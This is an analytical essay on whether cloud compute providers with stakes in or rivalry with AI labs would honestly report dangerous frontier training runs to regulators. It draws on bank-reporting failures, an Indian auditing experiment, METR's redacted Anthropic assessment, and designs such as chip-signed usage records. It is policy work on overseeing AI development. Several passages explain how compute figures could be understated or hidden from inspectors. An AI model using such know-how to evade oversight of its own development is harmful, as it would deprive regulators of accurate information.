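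A provider that competes with a customer could mislead a regulator without lying. Google's estimate of a customer's computing can double depending on whether it assumes 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and Google could report the higher estimate as a precaution. It could also report quickly on a competitor and slowly on a lab it partly owns. Every report might be accurate, but together they would give a false picture of which labs were taking the most risk. A regulator would notice this only by comparing the provider's reports on all its customers and on its own lab.

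According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's prospectus already warns investors that cloud providers may give priority to other customers' computing needs, "including competitors in which they have invested". A lab can complain openly about being denied chips in this way, because that is a commercial decision, but if it complained about a safety report it would look as if it had something to hide.

Rivals can still be useful informants. A company that trains frontier models is better able to recognise a dangerous experiment than one that only rents out compute, and its report may be both self-interested and true. A rival may also report too little, as Davis's point about overcorrection suggests. Google might keep quiet about a real danger at SSI because it feared everyone would dismiss the warning as an attack on a competitor.

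### Google and Nvidia at SSI

Google may have more reason to report SSI than to protect it, because it has a much larger stake in SSI's competitor Anthropic. The size of Alphabet's reported stake in SSI is unknown, but even 10% would be worth $3.2 billion at SSI's 2025 valuation of $32 billion. A 1% fall in SSI's value would then cost Alphabet $32 million. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $147 billion at the offer price. If a delay at SSI made Anthropic 0.1% more valuable, Google would gain $147 million, before counting any benefit to DeepMind. These percentages are illustrative.

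The main cost to Google of reporting SSI would probably be lost business from other customers. Anthropic alone has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, and it would have reason to reconsider further orders if Google seemed to be using safety reports against competitors. Google's interest in keeping other labs' trust may therefore protect SSI more than SSI's own rent does.

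Nvidia has more to lose at SSI. It reportedly invested $5 billion there in 2026, so a 1% fall in SSI's value would cost it about $50 million. If a failure to report had a 50% chance of being discovered, a penalty of just over $100 million would make Nvidia report. But because SSI's value depends on its research, news that the research was unsafe could make the whole stake worthless. The penalty would then have to exceed $10 billion, even without counting lost chip sales.

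A delay at SSI might raise the value of Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, but Nvidia has no frontier model of its own to promote. Nvidia seems more likely to stay silent about SSI than to exaggerate. Because SSI's shares are not publicly traded, a loss on them might not appear in Nvidia's accounts until SSI's next funding round, which could make Nvidia slightly less reluctant to report.

### SpaceX and Anthropic

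SpaceX competes with Anthropic but has come to depend on its rent. In May 2026, SpaceX leased Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre, which has roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. An analyst quoted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) estimated that SpaceX's own Grok models brought in less than $1 billion a year. Anthropic has since agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

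*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's rent at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, more than three times the analyst's estimate of Grok's annual revenue. By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). On revenue alone, SpaceX would lose far more from Anthropic's failure than Grok could soon gain. But a company that believed the first lab to reach superintelligence would dominate the industry might value delaying a rival by a few months more than the rent.

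After the May deal, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, publicly wrote that the company had the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg notes that the condition was not in the press release and may not be in the contract. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

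Musk's opinion of Anthropic has changed along with the business relationship. In February 2026 he called the company "evil", and three months later, when SpaceX leased it the data centre, he said nobody at Anthropic had set off his "evil detector". In July he wrote that he would "never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", as the Star-Telegram reported. He may have changed his mind because he learned more about Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell whether the rent influenced him.

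Taking back the machines would also be a poor substitute for a report. It could stop a dangerous project quickly, but SpaceX would not have to show anyone its evidence, and Anthropic could move the work to another supplier. A threat to take them back would be even less visible, because SpaceX could use it to make Anthropic change a safety practice or a price without the public hearing about either. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's filing shows that notice to end the agreement cannot be given before January 2027, so the threat may be more effective after that.

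### A provider with no stake or model

A company that only rents out machines has no shares in the lab to protect and no rival model to promote. It has no reason to exaggerate, and the only direct cost of reporting is the business it might lose. Oracle comes close to this position with OpenAI.

Losing a lab's business can still greatly reduce a provider's revenue, because specialised cloud companies often have very few customers. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's prospectus, whereas Anthropic's contract is worth only about 6% of AWS's sales. Losing its largest customer could threaten a heavily indebted provider's survival. Such a provider's independence from a lab depends on having other customers as well as on not owning the lab's shares.

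### TD Bank

When an American bank suspects that a customer's transaction involves a crime, it must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer, so filing should lose it little business. If a bank with a clear duty to report and a confidential way to do so still stays silent, a compute provider with neither is unlikely to report more reliably.

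TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges that included conspiring to launder money. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports Justice Department penalties of $1.89 billion. FinCEN imposed a further $1.3 billion penalty and found that the bank had wilfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. Penalties from other regulators brought the total to about $3 billion.

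Much of the bank's failure to report came from not looking. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automatic monitoring. Senior executives kept the budget flat from year to year even as profits and risks rose, a policy known inside the bank as the "flat cost paradigm". The bank postponed or cancelled improvements to its monitoring even after regulators and its own auditors repeatedly raised concerns. A compute provider could likewise save money and avoid awkward discoveries by never paying for tools that identify large training runs.

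In other cases, the bank had clear warnings. It told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers. More than $5 billion moved through accounts it had already decided to close. According to ForkLog, the bank did not report one group of customers with large volumes of suspicious transactions until law enforcement had inquired about them several times. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023.

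Some employees colluded with the criminals. One network laundered more than $470 million, much of it deposited in cash, and gave staff gift cards worth more than $57,000. The U.S. Treasury (2024) described the gift cards as bribes for filing false or misleading reports. This resembles the collusion that Heim and colleagues fear, except that the employees acted for themselves. Even a penalty of billions of dollars on the company may not deter an employee who can profit personally and expects never to bear any of it.

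FinCEN had already fined the bank $37.5 million in September 2013 for failing to report nearly $1 billion in suspicious transactions connected with a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. The failures behind the bank's 2024 guilty plea began in January 2014 and lasted almost ten years. Evidently the first fine was too small, or a second seemed too unlikely, to change how the bank worked.

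US law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks a working programme against money laundering. The Justice Department sought this maximum for the first time in its case against TD Bank, according to *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*. The fine came to about $1.8 billion over nearly ten years, and prosecutors reduced it by 20% because the bank had partly cooperated. A provider in Amazon's position would have to pay the same daily fine for more than 17 years to reach the $3.22 billion in the table.

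TD Bank is an extreme case and does not show how often banks stay silent. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, so most of them clearly do report. A bank has millions of customers, and losing one usually does it little harm, but a compute provider may have only a few customers large enough to train a frontier model, and each is worth far more to it.

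### Too many reports

Heavier fines can make reports less useful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models banks that watch for money laundering and a government that uses their reports to choose whom to investigate. If the fine for missing a real case is too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are only slightly suspicious. The extra reports make serious cases harder to pick out, so the government ends up with less information.

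The same thing could happen with compute providers, which will rarely be sure that what they have seen is reportable. Let *q* be the probability that it is. A self-interested provider then reports when *qpF* + *g* > *c*. Suppose *g* is zero, the chance of discovery is one in two and the fine is just over $3.22 billion, enough to make Amazon report a violation by Anthropic that it was certain of. If Amazon were only half sure, it would stay silent. But it would report a smaller customer, whose loss would cost it $1 million, on a suspicion with only about a 1-in-1,600 chance of being right.

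A single large fine could therefore produce many weak reports about small customers and none about the largest. This problem would be smaller if the duty to report covered only customers with enough chips for a frontier training run. There are so few of these, perhaps ten, that a regulator could read every report about them.

Evidence from Italy suggests that closer supervision can increase reporting without this drawback. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential records from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to measure how the number and quality of banks' reports changed after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authority followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones.

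Takáts's argument is about excessive fines, so these findings do not refute it. Inspectors can show a bank what it has been missing, while a fine mainly makes the bank more afraid of missing something. The quality of reports also matters, not just their number. America's Credit Unions' *TD Bank to Pay Record $3 Billion for BSA/AML Violations* quotes FinCEN's finding that many of TD Bank's reports were so inaccurate that they were "misleading to law enforcement".

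### Providers that have acted against customers

In January 2021, AWS stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, days after the attack on the US Capitol. This is one of the best-known cases of a cloud company acting against a customer, none of which concern the safety of an AI lab's models. AWS said that over several weeks it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence. These warnings were private, and AWS cut Parler off only when the danger was already public. Parler was also a small customer, so AWS lost little revenue by dropping it.

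In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence that supported parts of the story. The case suggests that a provider can learn enough from billing and correspondence to act. But Microsoft acted only after journalists published the accusation, and it kept its other business with Israel's defence ministry.

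Bloomberg reported another case in January 2025, in which Microsoft's security researchers saw people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, a competing Chinese lab, and Microsoft alerted OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so it had a financial interest in protecting OpenAI's technology and little to lose by accusing DeepSeek. It would have been much harder for Microsoft to report a danger at OpenAI itself, because doing so could have hurt its investment.

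## How a provider's report could be made trustworthy

A government that received a report from Google about SSI would need some reason to believe it. Google's engineers might be honest and know how to measure a training run. But officials could not see the engineers' motives and would know that Google supplies SSI's compute, reportedly owns part of the company and competes with it.

A reporter is independent if nobody with a stake in the report can reward, punish or overrule them. People who can't check a report themselves have less reason to doubt it if it comes from an independent reporter. Such a reporter may still be lazy or mistaken, though, and it's possible to be scrupulous without being independent.

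Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate requirements for anyone who assesses its models. To be independent, an evaluator should hold no shares in the lab and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Amazon and Google, which together own nearly 30% of Anthropic, would fail that test. A government could look for a more independent party to write the report, or it could give the provider so little discretion over the report that the provider's motives hardly matter.

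### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that independence changes what people report comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor takes readings in three seasons and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

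Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that some reports sold for as little as 10,000 rupees.

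With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment, starting in 2009, on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

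Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings that re-checks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

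False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid them. So the reform changed how the same firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for very high readings. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at around $1,300 a plant and, much more tentatively, its benefits at $7,300.

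The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but they had not randomised it separately. They also warned that re-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the scheme ran for longer, and that the results might not apply in other industries.

### From factories to data centres

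A compute provider, like a Gujarat auditor under the old rules, is paid by the company it would report on. But a government can't assign SSI a new compute provider at random each year, because labs write their software for particular chips and their contracts run for years. The government could instead assign an auditor to inspect the provider's records, and pay the auditor from a levy on all large providers. The auditor would then depend on neither the provider nor the lab, though the provider would still keep the records.

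Re-checking works well for compute use, because a second person can count the chips and hours again. It is much harder to re-check whether a lab's precautions are good enough. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others could verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor could therefore confirm that SSI had used 100,000 chips for 90 days far more reliably than that the resulting model was safe.

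Random assignment might help less than it did in Gujarat, where several dozen audit firms took part. Few organisations can judge a frontier training run, and a new auditor would spend months learning how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. But frontier labs are so few that inspectors could re-check every large training run, rather than a fifth of them.

The regulator's power to penalize also matters. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants at least once. No US regulator appears to have comparable power over a training run, so an accurate report about SSI might have no effect.

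Companies also like to choose their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform enacted in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Anthropic has publicly committed to independent assessment, but it still picks the assessors.

### METR's access to Anthropic

An evaluator working inside a lab can learn far more than a compute provider can, if the lab gives it access. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers might lose control of their systems, had such access at Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic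 was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

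METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they would not if a provider left something out of a report without saying so.

Much then depends on METR's independence. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier labs, although it gets extensive free access to the companies' models. This kind of independence is expensive, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. METR also still needs an invitation, and Anthropic could decline to invite it back, much as a Gujarat plant could drop an auditor who reported too much.

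That risk does not seem to have softened METR's findings. In May 2026, METR wrote that it did not think an earlier Anthropic risk report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Three months later, METR staff began work inside the company, where they could compare what Anthropic wrote in public and in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold, but it considered a figure above twofold plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

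Anthropic redacted parts of the report because competitors would read the published version, but a regulator could read the full one in confidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. Mowshowitz also backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Compute providers could make such assessments more reliable. METR reviewed training compute data from Anthropic, but Amazon and Google have their own records of how much computing Anthropic rented from them. An evaluator who could see both would not have to rely on Anthropic's total. SSI has not announced any arrangement like METR's, and Google could not give an evaluator access to SSI on the lab's behalf.

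### Triggers that leave the provider no choice

If a law specified exactly when Google must report and what it must include, Google's motives would matter less. A provider that wanted to protect a customer would break the law by staying silent, and one that competed with the customer would have little room to exaggerate. Reporting would also do a customer less harm, because Google would have to file the same kind of report on every large customer.

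A fixed trigger is cheap to run but crude, because a dangerous model may need little computing.

The wording of the trigger also matters. Gujarat's auditors tended to invent readings just under the legal limit, and a threshold set in operations would tempt providers to do the same. Google can halve its estimate of a customer's operations by assuming 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. It would have less freedom to adjust the result if it had to report figures straight from its billing system, such as the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours of use, which the regulator could then use to estimate operations itself.

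A low threshold would also make it less useful for a lab to stay just below it. Google's Ironwood TPUs need about 15 million chip-hours to do 10²⁶ operations at 40% of top speed with 8-bit numbers. Suppose providers had to report monthly on every customer that used more than one million chip-hours, equivalent to about 1,400 chips running constantly. A lab that stayed under that threshold with one provider would need more than a year to do 10²⁶ operations there.

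This would probably work well for SSI, which rents chips for research and has no public users to complicate the figures. Google would report the computing it supplies, and whoever runs SSI's Nvidia machines would report the rest. Officials would learn the scale of SSI's work, so SSI would have to trust the government to keep the reports secret.

### A separate reporting unit

Someone at the provider still has to prepare the figures. Putting that person in a reporting unit separate from sales and model development would remove their own conflicts, but the provider would still own shares in the lab and compete with it.

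Some evidence suggests that separation inside a company can help. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang of an agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had the more accurate judgment before it acted on it. A reporting unit at Google would therefore need the right to send its figures to the regulator without an executive's approval.

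The unit would also need a protected budget, since TD Bank's executives weakened their monitoring just by refusing to spend more on it. The unit's head should not report to the head of the cloud business, and a regulator could have a veto over the unit head's dismissal. Northrop's arrangement was stronger, because its compliance officer worked for the Defense Department and not for Northrop.

Google could easily afford such a unit. With a fixed trigger for reporting, a few people with access to billing records could handle the reports on SSI. If the law also required them to judge whether SSI's work was dangerous, they would need much more expertise and would be harder to keep separate from DeepMind.

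### Checking the figures against other records

A provider can understate a customer's computing without being caught only if nobody checks its figures against other records. Heim and colleagues complained in 2024 that neither Biden's executive order nor the EU's AI Act had developed practical spot checks. Most of the records needed for such checks already exist. The lab knows what it ordered and paid for, chip makers know how many chips they shipped, and the electricity company knows how much power the data center drew.

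Suppose Google told a regulator that SSI was using 50,000 Ironwood chips when SSI was actually using 100,000. Google says a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips draws nearly 10 megawatts, so the unreported chips would draw more than 50 megawatts. An inspector who compared the building's meter with Google's list of tenants would notice the gap.

Google could try to hide it by assigning the chips to another customer or to DeepMind. The inspector would therefore need figures for the whole building, including Google's own use, and would have to ask the other tenants to confirm theirs. Heim and colleagues want their scheme to cover computing that a company supplies to itself, so that an AI company could not avoid the rules by calling its use internal.

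These comparisons don't remove any of the provider's conflicts, but they make a false report riskier. In the earlier example of Amazon and Anthropic, raising the chance of discovery from one in two to nine in ten would cut the fine needed to deter a false report from $1.61 billion to about $180 million. That calculation allows for the fall in Anthropic's share price when the truth came out.

A check on a provider's report is most useful when it comes from someone with nothing to gain. SSI and Google could agree on a false figure for SSI's compute use. Nvidia knows how many of its chips SSI has ordered, but it owns part of SSI. An electricity company is probably more independent, since it has no obvious stake in which tenant uses the power. Some data centres generate their own power, however, and an inspector would have to install a meter at those sites.

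### Records signed by the chip

Chips could also produce usage records that are hard to alter. In one possible design, a counter adds up the operations a chip performs. Every hour, the chip issues a statement with its serial number, the time and the total, signed with its built-in key, as in attestation. Each statement includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so the fingerprints won't match if a statement is changed or missing. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures.

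*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposed a more ambitious system. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, in a form that inspectors could retrieve later. The lab would keep enough information to prove how it had trained that model. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could stockpile unmonitored chips.

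Signed records would stop a sales manager from changing a number, but would do much less to restrain the company that holds the signing keys. Google designs the TPUs it rents to SSI, so it could in principle make them sign a false total. Nvidia could vouch for its own chips independently of Google, but not of SSI. An outside laboratory would have to inspect the design and control the keys. Even then, the chip has no record of who is renting it, so Google would have to add SSI's name and SSI would have to confirm it.

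Secure counters would take years to reach most data centres, and a software update might give existing chips only a weaker version. Chip makers may also resist. In an August 2025 statement called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, Nvidia argued that hackers could exploit controls built into chips. A counter cannot switch a chip off, but Nvidia's foreign customers may not want one that reports to the US government.

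### Barring suppliers from owning or competing with labs

Structural separation would remove the investor and rival conflicts by forbidding a compute provider to own shares in the labs it supplies or to build competing models. Congress did something similar to railroads in 1906. Some railroads owned coal mines and also carried coal for competing mines, so they could charge those mines more or leave them short of wagons. The Hepburn Act barred railroads from carrying between states any goods they had produced or owned, except timber and whatever they needed to run the railroad.

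The rule had a large gap, because the Supreme Court decided in 1909 that a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company in which it only held shares. Courts later narrowed the gap by considering whether the railroad actually ran the coal company. A rule for AI that covered only a provider's own models would have the same gap, because Google could still supply Anthropic while owning 14% of it.

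Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, argued for similar limits on dominant technology companies in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). A company that competes with the businesses that depend on it can exploit their data and favour its own products. Khan thought rules against such conduct were hard to enforce because regulators have to keep watching the company. Separation removes the motive, and officials can check who owns a company much more easily than what its employees told each other.

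Under a full separation, Google would have to sell its stake in Anthropic. It would also have to choose between owning DeepMind and renting chips to other labs. Microsoft and Amazon would face much the same choice.

The main objection is that labs would lose capital and chips. Anthropic objected when the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stake in the company. In April 2026 alone, Amazon and Google together offered Anthropic up to $65 billion, which few other investors could have matched. If Google had to choose, it might also keep its TPUs for DeepMind, leaving other labs fewer chips to rent. The objection about capital is weaker for Anthropic now that it has large revenues and can sell shares to the public.

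It is much stronger for SSI, which has no revenue. A strict rule would have forced SSI to replace the $5 billion that Nvidia reportedly invested, or to buy its chips from someone else. SSI has raised money from ordinary investment firms before, so it might have managed, but probably with fewer machines.

Separation would also leave the supplier's conflict untouched, so even a company like CoreWeave would need a fixed trigger and outside checks.

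A milder rule could separate designing the chips from running the data centres. Google would still design TPUs and own DeepMind, but other companies would house the chips and rent them to labs. SSI may be able to choose this arrangement without a law once Oracle begins renting out TPUs in 2027.
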